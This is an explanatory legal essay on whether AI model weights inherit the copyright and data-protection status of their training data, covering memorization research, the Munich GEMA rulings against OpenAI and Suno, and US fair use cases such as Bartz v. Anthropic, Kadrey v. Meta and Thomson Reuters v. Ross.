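# Should Model Weights Inherit the Legal and Ethical Status of Their Training Data?

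## Model weights, training data and what it means to inherit a status

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns from a training dataset. Together with the code that runs them, they determine what the model outputs. The items in the dataset often have a legal or ethical status of their own. For example, a novel can be under copyright, a medical letter can be personal data, and a database can have a license that forbids resale. Courts, regulators and scholars disagree about whether the weights take on any of these statuses. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. If weights are legally a copy of a book, then everyone who downloads them makes another copy, even if nobody prompts the model for the book.

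### How training produces weights

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of connected nodes, or simple computing units. A weight is the strength of one connection and sets how much one node influences another, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) explain in *The Files Are in the Computer*. A linear regression, which fits a line to data, has only a handful of weights, or coefficients, and anyone could compute them from summary statistics, as Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*. A large language model has billions of weights, which gives it the capacity to retain details of individual records.

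A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "once upon a", a model with fairy tales in its training data will probably rank "time" highest. To train a model, a program feeds it text and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is larger when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the loss, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. It repeats this across the whole dataset.

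The probability of a longer passage follows by multiplication. For a prompt p and a passage with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

P(y₁…yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound into enormous differences over a passage. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, it has about a one in a quadrillion chance of producing the whole passage. At 0.99 per token, the chance is about 60 percent. So a model that reliably produces a long, unusual passage word for word has probabilities weighted very heavily toward that text.

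The weights only supply the probabilities. A separate procedure picks each token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. The random draw is why the same prompt can give different answers with the same weights.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which are trained differently. The training program adds noise to an image, the network estimates the clean image, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, distinguishes the mathematical objective of this training, which is to rebuild training images from noisy versions, from the developer's goal, which is to generate new images. Some of a diffusion model's outputs are still near-duplicates of images it trained on.

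### What remains when the dataset is gone

Once training ends, the model runs without its dataset, so the developer can delete the data and keep the weights. The weights file has no list of training items and no separate section for each book or photograph. Lemley and Cooper nevertheless hold that weights "store" information about the data, since the data shaped the probabilities that the weights encode. They add that even the people who build models typically cannot say precisely what a model has retained or where.

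A model's file size gives a rough idea of how little of each training item it can retain on average. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, described its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022 as two billion images squeezed into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, the space of a letter or two of text, so nearly all of the images can have left only a faint trace, mixed with the traces of many others. But individual images can survive in much more detail. Using only the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", Carlini and his co-authors got Stable Diffusion to output a slightly grainy version of a particular photograph of her from the training set. Brännvall and colleagues accordingly place trained models anywhere between an aggregate statistic and a copy of the original records.

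Outsiders can also use weights to learn something about a dataset they have never seen. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) describes a method for models that a developer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Using only the published weights, the method selects texts from a large corpus to stand in for the missing data. A model trained on these substitutes performs nearly as well as the original. The selected texts may or may not include the original ones.

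Deleting the training data removes a way to check what the weights retain. Suppose a model makes a statement about a patient, and someone wants to know whether the statement depends on that patient's record. The cleanest test compares a model trained with the record to one trained without it. Brännvall and colleagues describe a person who withdraws consent after a model's release, when the training data is gone and nobody can repeat that comparison for that person. A developer who deletes the dataset out of caution may therefore find it harder to show that the weights retain nothing.

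### Which statuses, and two ways to inherit them

A training item can have several statuses at once, and some of them come from what the item contains. It is copyrighted if it includes original expression that somebody owns. In EU law, it is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, gives a patient's medical record as an example in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026). An item is secret if its value depends on others not knowing it, as with a manufacturing process, or if someone disclosed it in confidence. A few kinds of material, most clearly images of child sexual abuse, are illegal to possess.

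Other statuses depend on how the item reached the developer. It may be licensed on conditions, such as research use only, or obtained unlawfully, through piracy, hacking or a breach of confidence. The same text can therefore have a status at one company but not at another. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), Judge William Alsup held that the AI developer's training on copyrighted books was fair use, the US defense that permits some unlicensed copying after a court weighs four factors. He did not extend that ruling to the company's library of pirated books, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) recounts. People with rights over the data may still assert them when the model's weights carry a permissive license, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

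Weights might be said to inherit a status on two different grounds. Inheritance by content is the claim that weights take on the status of their training data because they contain that data. Inheritance by origin is the claim that they take it on because a developer made them from that data, whatever they contain. Two novels in the training data of Meta's Llama models show how these claims can lead to different results. When Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B a short snippet from the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, it generated nearly the whole book. A similar attempt with Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* produced new prose with a few of Kadrey's characters in it. The two novelists are in the same position under inheritance by origin but, at least on present evidence, in different positions under inheritance by content.

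The two theories also require different proof. A content claim needs tests on the model, while an origin claim needs records of what the developer collected and how. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts generally rejected early plaintiffs' argument that a model is an infringing derivative work simply because it was trained on their works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an association of copyright owners, made a weaker origin argument in a brief against OpenAI, saying that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. Under that argument, the source of the books counts against the developer even if no line of them can be recovered from the weights.

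A model can also inherit a status item by item or as a whole. Copyright usually works item by item, so a disk with two films on it is a copy of each, and each owner has a separate claim. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) applies the same approach to weights. Its test, quoted by the law firm Cline Williams in *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part Three in Series on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is whether the model has retained or memorized substantial protectable expression from the work in question. Data protection tends to apply to the whole. If a dataset mixes anonymous and personal data and the two aren't handled separately, the EDPB treats all of it as containing personal data. Even when a claim covers only some items, the remedy can affect the whole model. The *New York Times* sued over its own articles and asked for the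 destruction of OpenAI's GPT models.

### Memorization, extraction, regurgitation and reconstruction

Content claims depend on what is in the weights. Researchers describe this with distinct terms that lawyers often confuse, and Cooper and Grimmelmann define four of them.

- Memorization: a model has memorized a piece of training data when it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece.
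- Reconstruction: obtaining the near-exact copy from the model by any means, including means other than prompting.
- Regurgitation: the model's output of a near-exact copy, whether or not the user wanted one.
- Extraction: regurgitation that a user brings about on purpose.

The definition of memorization excludes much of what a model learns. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate this with generated pictures of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident. Anyone would recognize the character, and the owner of *Star Wars* might object, but the training data contained no such picture. The model generalized by combining what it had learned about Vader and about bicycle accidents.

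Memorization is a state of the weights that arises during training. Regurgitation and extraction happen later, when someone uses the model. They are evidence of memorization, because a short prompt does not contain the text or image that the model outputs. But the absence of such outputs does not show that the model has memorized nothing. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare Google Books, where Google holds scans of complete books but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search snippets. The withheld pages are still in the database, and an AI company can likewise block an output without changing the weights.

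A capable model will complete some sentences correctly just because they are predictable. To avoid mistaking this for memorization, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, compare the probability the model assigns to a training passage with the probabilities it assigns to similar passages it never trained on. They count only probability above that baseline as evidence of memorization. A passage that doesn't exceed the baseline may still be in the weights, so the test can't show that a model did not memorize it.

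### Three views and one example

The first of the three main views is that weights are a copy of whatever they have memorized. *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) bases this view on the US copyright statute. It argues that the weights are a stable file from which a machine can recover the work, and that adding an output filter doesn't change either fact.

According to the transformation view, the weights derive from the data, but training has changed the data's form and purpose, so the question is whether the law permits that change.

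Others hold that weights are something new, a record of patterns across the dataset, and do not inherit the status of any item in it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), by Haviv and colleagues, supports part of this position by arguing that reconstruction experiments do not necessarily show that a copy exists in the model.

Suppose a developer trains a model on a copyrighted novel, a patient's letter to a hospital and a million web pages. The developer bought the novel, the letter leaked after a break-in, and anyone can read the web pages. Testers then extract nearly all of the novel from the model. When they enter the patient's name, the model outputs one sentence from the letter, which gives the diagnosis. The only text they recover from the web pages is boilerplate that thousands of sites share.

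| View | The novel | The patient's letter | The web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | The weights are a copy, and the novelist's reproduction right covers them | Perhaps too little for a copy of the letter, but enough to hold the patient's personal data | No copy of any page, so far as the tests show, beyond the boilerplate |
| Transformation | Lawful if a defense such as fair use covers the training | Hard to justify, since a change of form does not excuse the use of a leaked medical letter | Lawful for most pages; in the EU, owners can opt out |
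| Something new | No status in the weights; the novelist can object to the output | No status in the weights; the wrongs are the leak, the collection and the disclosure | No status in the weights, and little for any page's owner to object to |

Every row of the table has the same facts about the novel, but the rows differ on what those facts show. Anyone who thinks weights are something new has to explain where several hundred pages of the novel came from. One answer is that the output depends too much on the prompt and the generation process to prove what the weights contain. Lemley and Cooper reject this answer because, they argue, the model itself generates the text.

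Copyright and privacy law can treat the same letter differently. One sentence may be an insubstantial part of the letter for copyright purposes, yet disclose everything the patient wanted to keep private. The EDPB's draft guidelines offer a way to sort such cases. Someone may infer from the statement "Green is a popular colour" that a man named Connor likes green, but the statement is not data about Connor, because the inference rests on the population at large. That reasoning does not cover the diagnosis if a model trained without the letter could not have produced it. The guidelines also weaken the argument that transforming personal data is enough to avoid legal obligations, since they treat even anonymising it as processing that needs a legal basis. If the testers had recovered nothing of the letter, a content claim would have lost its evidence, but an origin claim would have been unaffected.

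The something-new view fits the web pages best, because each page moved the weights only slightly and most of what the model learned from it also appears on thousands of others. But a million pages will include some unusual text, perhaps a poem found on only one site, and the testers' failure to extract it does not show that it is absent from the weights. An item-by-item approach would have to assess that poem separately. If the EDPB's rule for mixed datasets carries over to weights, the patient's one sentence is enough to bring the entire weights file under EU data protection law, including everything the model learned from the novel and the web pages.

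## The view that weights are a copy of what they memorize

Copyright law defines a copy by what people can get out of an object, and the copy view applies that definition to weights. It also relies on the factual inference that if a model outputs a text, picture or song, its weights contain that work. In 2025 and 2026, a court in Munich accepted both steps in two lawsuits by GEMA, the society that manages rights for German composers, lyricists and music publishers.

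### What the law counts as a copy

The US Copyright Act defines copies as material objects that hold a work in fixed form, by any method, and from which people can perceive, reproduce or communicate it, directly or with the aid of a machine. The fixation must last more than a transitory period. As Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, a Blu-ray disc of *Barbie* is a copy of the film because a player can show it. If the owner moves the film to a solid-state drive, lowers the resolution and changes the file format, the drive is a copy too. They call the definition functional, meaning that an object is a copy of a work if someone can reconstruct enough of the work from it.

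Cooper and Grimmelmann use "copy" in the legal sense when they say that a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. They don't object if someone prefers to say, in ordinary speech, that the drive contains a low-resolution version of *Barbie*.

EU law reaches a similar result with broader wording. The Copyright Directive of 2001 gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", whether direct or indirect, temporary or permanent, in whole or in part. The EU's Court of Justice has applied this even to fragments of a broadcast that exist briefly in a satellite decoder's memory. German courts look for a physical fixation that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, if necessary through a device. A weights file stays the same until someone changes or deletes it, so it is durable enough for either legal system, and the dispute is over whether it contains the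 work.

The US Copyright Office's 2025 report on AI training says that whether weights are a copy under the reproduction right depends on whether the model has retained substantial protectable expression, which has to be decided case by case. The report does not bind courts, and its test excludes a good deal of material that is not protectable. For example, a model may output an alphabetical list of the fifty US states from memory, but nobody owns that list. Length does not determine what is protectable either. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite one US court that found "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug enough to infringe the film's copyright, and another that refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal sort of deodorant".

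### From the output back to the weights

Nobody can open a weights file and read a novel in it, so people who hold this view infer what the weights contain from the model's outputs. For example, Stable Diffusion reproduced a photograph of Ann Graham Lotz from a prompt containing only her name. Her name does not specify lighting or framing, and Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that this information must have been in the weights because it could not have been anywhere else. They compare this inference to the way astronomers detect black holes from nearby radiation. They also point to research on unlearning, since trying to remove someone's address from a trained model would make little sense if the model did not encode it.

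The economist Tyler Cowen mocked this kind of reasoning by saying that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and convert its length into English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that the text comes from the measuring instructions, which could produce any other text just as well. The same is true of a program that outputs whatever the user types. A generative model is different because users cannot extract most things from it, however cleverly they prompt.

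They illustrate the difference with ChatGPT. When given the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* and asked to repeat it, ChatGPT did so, but it repeated a newly written parody about spices and a diner equally well, so neither result is evidence of memorization. In an earlier experiment, researchers told ChatGPT to repeat the word "book" forever. It eventually stopped and output, among other things, a near-exact biography of the novelist Holly Black. The useful evidence is therefore the part of an output that the prompt did not supply. If that part is long and specific enough to rule out coincidence, it probably came from the weights.

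Even if model weights are a copy of a memorized work, they do not necessarily infringe its copyright. The work may be in the public domain, the developer may have a license, or fair use may apply. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on how courts should decide the pending lawsuits.

### Nine song lyrics: GEMA v OpenAI

The Landgericht München I, a court of first instance, decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). The case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models 4 and 4o on these lyrics.

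GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, and in some cases for the chorus or a verse. ChatGPT did not search the web. Some tests used custom assistants whose instructions described them as experts able to reproduce song lyrics correctly and completely. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of five of the lyrics. For the other four, the judges relied on shorter passages surrounded by invented text. The shortest was four lines of "Männer", or 15 words. The judges found each passage original enough to be protected on its own.

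OpenAI argued that GEMA had provoked these outputs. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a 13-part riddle whose one-word answers formed lines from two of the songs. LG München I thought the example helped GEMA. The riddle led the chatbot to the words one at a time, much as Cowen's measuring instructions do, whereas GEMA's prompts supplied little more than a title. The court ruled out chance given the length and complexity of the lyrics, citing Cooper and Grimmelmann's essay.

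OpenAI also said that its parameters reflect relationships between words across the whole dataset and contain no distinct record of any lyric. The judges answered that the law does not require a distinct record. It was enough that the model could generate token sequences in which the lyrics were recognizable, and the judges left open how memorization works in detail. A chatbot and a screen made the lyrics perceptible, as a player does for the contents of a disc. The judges added that weights would still be a copy if recovering the work took full access to the parameters and special knowledge. Dreier/Schulze, a leading German commentary on copyright, takes the opposite view on this last point.

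OpenAI's main defense was the text and data mining exception, which permits copying lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. The court agreed that the exception applies to AI training in principle. A developer may copy texts to assemble a dataset and convert them into a machine-readable format, because those copies serve the analysis. It may also store what the analysis finds, such as rules of syntax or common word choices, in the weights, because copyright does not protect bare information. But the exception covers only copies made for mining, and lyrics that remain in the finished model serve no further analysis.

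OpenAI weakened this defense by describing the output of training data as a rare bug that it was working to fix. LG München I observed that an unintended copy can hardly have been made for mining. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy. They reasoned that lawmakers had allowed mining without payment on the assumption that it barely harms authors, and that this assumption fails when the model keeps the work. This reasoning does not depend on GEMA's opt-out from mining, so it would also protect a songwriter who had never opted out.

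### Six songs: GEMA v Suno

Suno is a US company whose system generates songs on request. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled on five complete songs and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Nobody disputed that Suno had trained versions 3.5 and 4 of its system on all six. This time GEMA claimed rights in the music, not the words. Its staff and lawyers entered the full original lyrics, the title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices", but gave no instructions on melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each prompt unchanged and submitted one output per song.

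| Song | Identical prompts |
|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 |
| "Forever Young" | 12 |
| "Rasputin" | 8 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | 4 |

The judges compared the songs by ear and from sheet music. They found that the output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had the same key and tempo as the original and an almost identical melody in the chorus, with smaller changes elsewhere. They inferred from such matches that the songs were in the model.

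Critics have focused on the prompts. The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights* calls it shaky to describe a prompt with the complete lyrics as "simple and open-ended". The court, LG München I, answered that words settle the number of syllables and the pattern of stress, but not the pitches, chords or speed. The same text can be sung as a slow ballad or a fast dance track, so the lyrics don't account for the melody in the output. The court also relied on *Bob's Confetti*, a 2025 study in which Roh and colleagues gave Suno nonsense text that imitated the sound and rhyme of real lyrics and got music very close to the originals. The study suggests that the sound of the lyrics is a powerful cue for the model, but it can't supply a melody it doesn't include.

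The court was right that repeating the prompt does not steer the model, because the same prompt and weights give the same probabilities each time. But repetition gives more chances for a coincidence, and GEMA picked the output that showed the infringement most strikingly. Suno returns two recordings per prompt, so 176 prompts produce 352. As a rough calculation, if each of 20 notes had four equally likely options, the chance of hitting one particular melody at least once in 352 attempts would be about one in three billion. Genre conventions limit the options in real melodies, so a chance match is more likely than this suggests, but the match for "Atemlos" covered the verse, chorus and bridge, and Suno itself did not argue that it was chance.

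GEMA did lose one claim because of the number of attempts. LG München I held that Suno had not made the songs available on demand, since a user who may need 176 tries cannot get the song whenever they choose. The court did not treat the low success rate as a reason to doubt that the weights contained the songs. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* predicts that the treatment of repeated prompts will be a focus of the appeal.

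Suno trained its models in the United States but stored them on servers in Germany to give German users quick responses. The court treated this storage as the act of reproduction in Germany. Only the copy view has this practical effect, because if weights were not a copy of anything, Suno could put them on a German server without reproducing a song there. Suno later said that it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The judges disregarded the statement because it came too late, and added that only a binding undertaking with a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition.

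The text and data mining exception did not protect Suno, for the same reason as in the OpenAI case and also because the exception requires lawful access. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube by circumventing the "rolling cipher", a measure that hides the real address of each media file to prevent downloads. This part of the ruling concerns the origin of the data and would count against Suno even if its models had memorized nothing.

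The injunction has four parts. Suno must not:

- copy the six works in the United States to train a music model;
- store them in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures" in such a model;
- communicate them to the public in Germany by offering the model or an application that uses it;
- reproduce or distribute altered versions of them as outputs.

Each breach can cost up to €250,000 or lead to detention for up to six months. The court itself applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use. It did not order Suno to destroy its models, and pointed out that Suno could take a license instead. In the OpenAI case, it had refused a six-month grace period because OpenAI had known of the complaint for a year and said it needed six months to train a new model.

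Neither judgment is final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the OpenAI case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported on 19 August 2026 that the OpenAI appeal was still open and that Suno could appeal too. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce the injunctions if it posts security, which is €150,000 for each part of the Suno order. Förster (2026) notes that some German legal scholars agree with the OpenAI ruling on copies in the model, but the court that issued it conceded in the ruling that no prevailing opinion had formed. The same court declined Suno's request to refer its case to the Court of Justice, PPC Land reports. *Like Company v Google*, which is already before the Court of Justice, may still clarify when memorization counts as reproduction.

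### How far the comparison with MP3 and JPEG holds

In both judgments the court compared weights to compressed files. An MP3 encoder discards sound that people cannot hear, yet saving a song as an MP3 is a reproduction under EU law, so a file can lose detail and still be a copy. This mattered for Suno because its system cuts recordings into pieces of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and deliberately drops detail when it encodes them. The court also compared weights to progressive JPEG, an image format that scatters information about a picture across the file. If such a file is a copy, weights can be one too, even if nobody can point to where a song is in them.

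An MP3 encoder, however, takes one recording and is designed to reproduce it. The decoder needs only the file to return the same recording every time. Suno designed its model to generate new music from what it learned from millions of recordings, and GEMA needed the lyrics and up to 176 attempts to get a song out. The JPEG comparison is also loose, because all the scattered data in a JPEG belongs to one picture, whereas a model uses the same weights to generate many different songs.

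The difference in purpose matters little legally. The reproduction right does not depend on what a file is for, and in the OpenAI case the lack of intent hurt the defense. Reliability matters more, because it bears on whether the work is in the file at all. For text, it can be measured exactly, because any language model can serve as a compressor. A standard method called arithmetic coding turns a passage to which the model gives probability P into about −log₂ P bits, and anyone with the same model can decode the passage perfectly. A passage of fifty tokens, about 25 words, takes roughly 1,000 bits as plain text. It shrinks to less than one bit if the model gives each token a probability of 0.99, and to 50 bits if each probability is 0.5.

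In the first case, the passage can be recovered from the prompt and the weights with almost no added information. If the text is unusual enough that general knowledge of the language would not predict it, the weights have functioned as a compressed file. In the second case, someone still has to supply 50 bits that the weights lack. The same model can be in the first case for one text and the second for another, so the comparison to a compressed file can be accurate for a memorized chorus but misleading for the model as a whole.

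Suno also argued that its weights were too small to store the training data. LG München I called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the model stored everything, and only six songs were at issue. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, on the intellectual property blog IPKat, makes a related point against the OpenAI ruling, citing an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. That is far too little for a whole training set, but it does not show that a particular song is missing. At that rate, a 25-word chorus would need the capacity of only about 300 parameters, and large models have billions.

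### Fragments, patterns and probabilities

*Lost in (incidental) memorization* also objects that the Munich court (LG München I) relied on small fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, to infer that the model is a copy. Part of the answer is that EU law covers partial reproduction, and the judges examined whether each fragment was itself an original creation. But if a model outputs a chorus followed by invented verses, that is only evidence that it has memorized the chorus. In the OpenAI judgment, the court nevertheless wrote that the lyrics had gone "completely" into the parameters, which goes further than the evidence for four of the nine songs. In the Suno judgment, it explained that memorization need not be complete or exact, as long as the model takes some of the work's content and not just information about it.

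The revised definition is looser than Cooper and Grimmelmann's, which requires a near-exact copy of a substantial portion. The court looked for recognizable creative elements, and by that standard alone it would be hard to distinguish a memorized picture from a new scene with a recognizable Darth Vader. A claim that the weights contain a particular training item depends on that distinction, though German law may not need it, since it also treats an adaptation in fixed form as a reproduction.

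Better tests were possible. The baseline comparison that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues use for text might be adapted to melodies. Suno asked for an expert report on whether its model had stored or memorized the songs. LG München I refused, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs and partly because whether weights are a reproduction is a question of law. The lack of another explanation is strong evidence that the weights contained something of the songs, but weaker evidence of how much.

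Suno's more fundamental objection was that weights contain only learned patterns. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reports that Suno described these as generalized features of the training data, such as syntactic, semantic and contextual relationships. This may well describe the mechanism accurately. *Lost in (incidental) memorization* likewise explains that memorized text depends on representations spread across the model and tied to its general language ability. But a pattern specific enough to generate one existing song is hard to distinguish from an encoding of that song, and the legal definitions do not depend on which term we use.

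Suno's legal expert proposed a stricter test, under which a copy must be a finished, precisely identifiable expression of the work, independent of context. The expert based this on a case in which the Court of Justice denied copyright protection to the taste of a spreadable cheese because taste is subjective and nobody can identify it precisely. LG München I replied that the cheese case concerns what counts as a work, and that a song is plainly a work.

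Suno also said that a raised probability of an output is not a stored work, because storage has to be stable and repeatable. The judges answered that the parameters are stable and that identical inputs always produce identical probabilities. This is correct, but it isn't enough to show that a model contains a copy of a work. A language model typically gives some probability, however tiny, to every possible text, and it cannot be a copy of all of them. The copy view needs a threshold for how probable a text must be to count as copied, and the court set none beyond requiring a recognizable result that chance could not explain.

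### The songs and the rest of the dataset

Suno trained its models on millions of recordings, and under the judgment the models are a copy of parts of six of them. The ruling leaves open the status of the weights with respect to the rest of the dataset. Under this view, a composer whose song only slightly influenced how the model generates disco basslines cannot claim that the weights reproduce the song, but may object to copies made while Suno assembled the dataset. PPC Land quotes the court as saying, "Not all models memorize their training data." Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) notes that the English High Court, on different evidence, found that Stable Diffusion's weights stored none of the works at issue in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

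In both Munich judgments, the court went further, writing that the text and data mining exception does not cover training on copyrighted works if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology. Read literally, this would remove the exception even for works that left no recoverable trace in the weights, because the model memorized other works. A narrower reading would withhold the exception only for the works a model has memorized, which fits better with a case about six named songs. Even then, a developer cannot be sure before training which works those will be, and the court placed that risk on the developer.

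## The view that weights are a transformation the law may permit

Once the Munich court had found GEMA's songs in the weights, the developers had few defenses left. American judges have mostly started instead with how the developer used the works. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup held that training a language model on books was lawful even if the finished model contained copies of them. On this view, the status of the weights depends on the purpose of the training, how the developer obtained the data, and the effect on the market for the originals.

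US copyright law uses the word "transform" in two ways, which causes confusion here. The statute defines a derivative work as one based upon earlier works, including any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted". Only the copyright owner may make or license one. A film transforms a novel in this sense, so the studio has to pay the novelist. In fair use law, a "transformative" use is one with a new purpose or character, and it counts in the user's favor. The Supreme Court adopted this second meaning in 1994, in a case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman". In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Court warned that reading it too broadly would narrow the owner's right to derivative works. Authors suing AI companies have argued that a model is a derivative work, while the companies answer that training is a transformative use.

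### The derivative work argument

One argument holds that a model and everything it generates are "based upon" the works it trained on, because the model could not exist without them. If this were right, an author could claim rights over a model without extracting a single line of their work from it. This is the purest version US courts have considered of the claim that a model inherits the status of its training data because it was made from that data.

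In 2023, the illustrator Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI and two other companies that offer image generators, arguing that every picture from Stable Diffusion was a derivative work of its training images. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in *Andersen v. Stability AI* that October, but let Andersen's claim about the copying of her pictures for training go ahead. He doubted that a derivative work claim could succeed unless the outputs were substantially similar to the artists' pictures, and the artists had conceded that outputs were unlikely to match any particular training image closely.

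Judge Vince Chhabria was blunter a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit over the Llama models by Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers. He called the theory that the models themselves are derivative works "nonsensical", since he saw no way to understand Llama as a recasting or adaptation of anyone's book. He also dismissed the claim that every output infringes, because the writers had not identified any output that resembled their work.

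Both judges sit in California, where the federal appeals court held in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984) that a work is not derivative unless it substantially copies the earlier one. Without that requirement, the words "based upon" would have almost no limit. A table of how often each word occurs in a novel comes entirely from the novel, but nobody would call it an adaptation. Similarly, the derivative work argument would give the owner of every image in a training set a claim to the whole model, even if the image left no discernible trace.

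The artists amended their complaint to argue instead that Stable Diffusion contains their works, citing extraction research and a remark by Stability's former head about compressing the training images. In August 2024 Orrick allowed this version to proceed. He wrote that a work's presence in the model as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" was no obstacle at that stage, but he did not decide whether the model in fact contained the works. So the California courts rejected the claim that a model is a derivative work because it was trained on copyrighted works, but left open the claim that it is a copy or a derivative work because it contains them.

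### Fair use in three cases

A developer can concede that it copied works and still rely on fair use. Under the statute, judges must consider the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copyrighted work, the amount used, and the effect on the work's market or value. They weigh these factors together, so favorable findings on three of the four do not guarantee that the defense succeeds.

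The first US appeal on AI training concerned a search engine, not a chatbot. Ross Intelligence, a startup, built it to answer legal questions with passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for training, according to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). Each memo paired a question with four to six passages, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant". Many questions came from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, attach to opinions. Ross trained its program on the memos to recognize which passages answer which questions.

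The table gives the outcome on each factor. The outcomes for Ross come from Judge Stephanos Bibas's 2025 trial ruling, as summarized in Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*. The Third Circuit appeals court affirmed that ruling on 29 September 2026.

| Factor | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey*: training | *Ross*: training |
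|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Authors | Ross |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Ross |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Authors | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair | Not fair | Fair | Not fair |

Alsup called Anthropic's use of books to train its models exceedingly transformative, comparing the models to a reader who learns from books in order to write something different. Chhabria also found a difference in purpose, since people read the plaintiffs' books for entertainment or education but use Llama for tasks as varied as translating and writing code. Ross's system, by contrast, answered legal research questions, as Westlaw does, and Ross advertised it as an alternative to Westlaw. The appeals court described this use as "minimally transformative at best", with training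 only an intermediate step toward a competing product, according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI…* (2026). In *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026), the commentator Brinsa concludes that the judges cared about what the model was for.

That conclusion limits how far developers can rely on the argument that training transforms the text. Turning text into weights changes its form almost completely, and Ross's training did that too. The change did not protect Ross, because its product served much the same purpose as the original. A developer who trains a model on textbooks to sell a tutoring service may therefore be in a weaker legal position than one who uses the same textbooks for a general chatbot, even if both sets of weights retain the same sentences.

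The nature of the work mattered less. Novels and memoirs are highly expressive, which helped the authors in both California cases but didn't change the result on training. Headnotes involve less creativity, since Westlaw limits them to 800 characters where possible and editors generally follow the court's own language. The appeals judges still found them original, because editors choose which point to cover and what context to include. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which expression loses protection if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. If that objection is correct, some text in training sets has no copyright status for weights to inherit, even if a model reproduces it exactly.

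All three developers copied whole works or whole headnotes. The judges asked whether that much copying was reasonable for the purpose and how much of the copied text reached the public, which made memorization relevant. Alsup noted that the plaintiffs did not accuse Anthropic of delivering infringing text to users, and that software screened the outputs. In *Kadrey*, even an expert using prompts designed to make Llama regurgitate could not get it to output more than about fifty words of any plaintiff's book. Ross's system displayed judicial opinions, not headnotes. So none of these rulings dealt with a developer whose product gave users long passages of the plaintiff's work.

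### Which market the judges protect

Training could hurt an author's income in several ways, and the judges disagreed most about which of them count. Nobody disputes that a chatbot which gives away a novel competes with it, but neither group of authors in California proved that this happened. Both groups also said they had lost the fees developers would otherwise have paid to train on their books, but Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument. Chhabria called it circular, because a copyright owner can always say the user should have paid, and the court is deciding whether the user had to pay.

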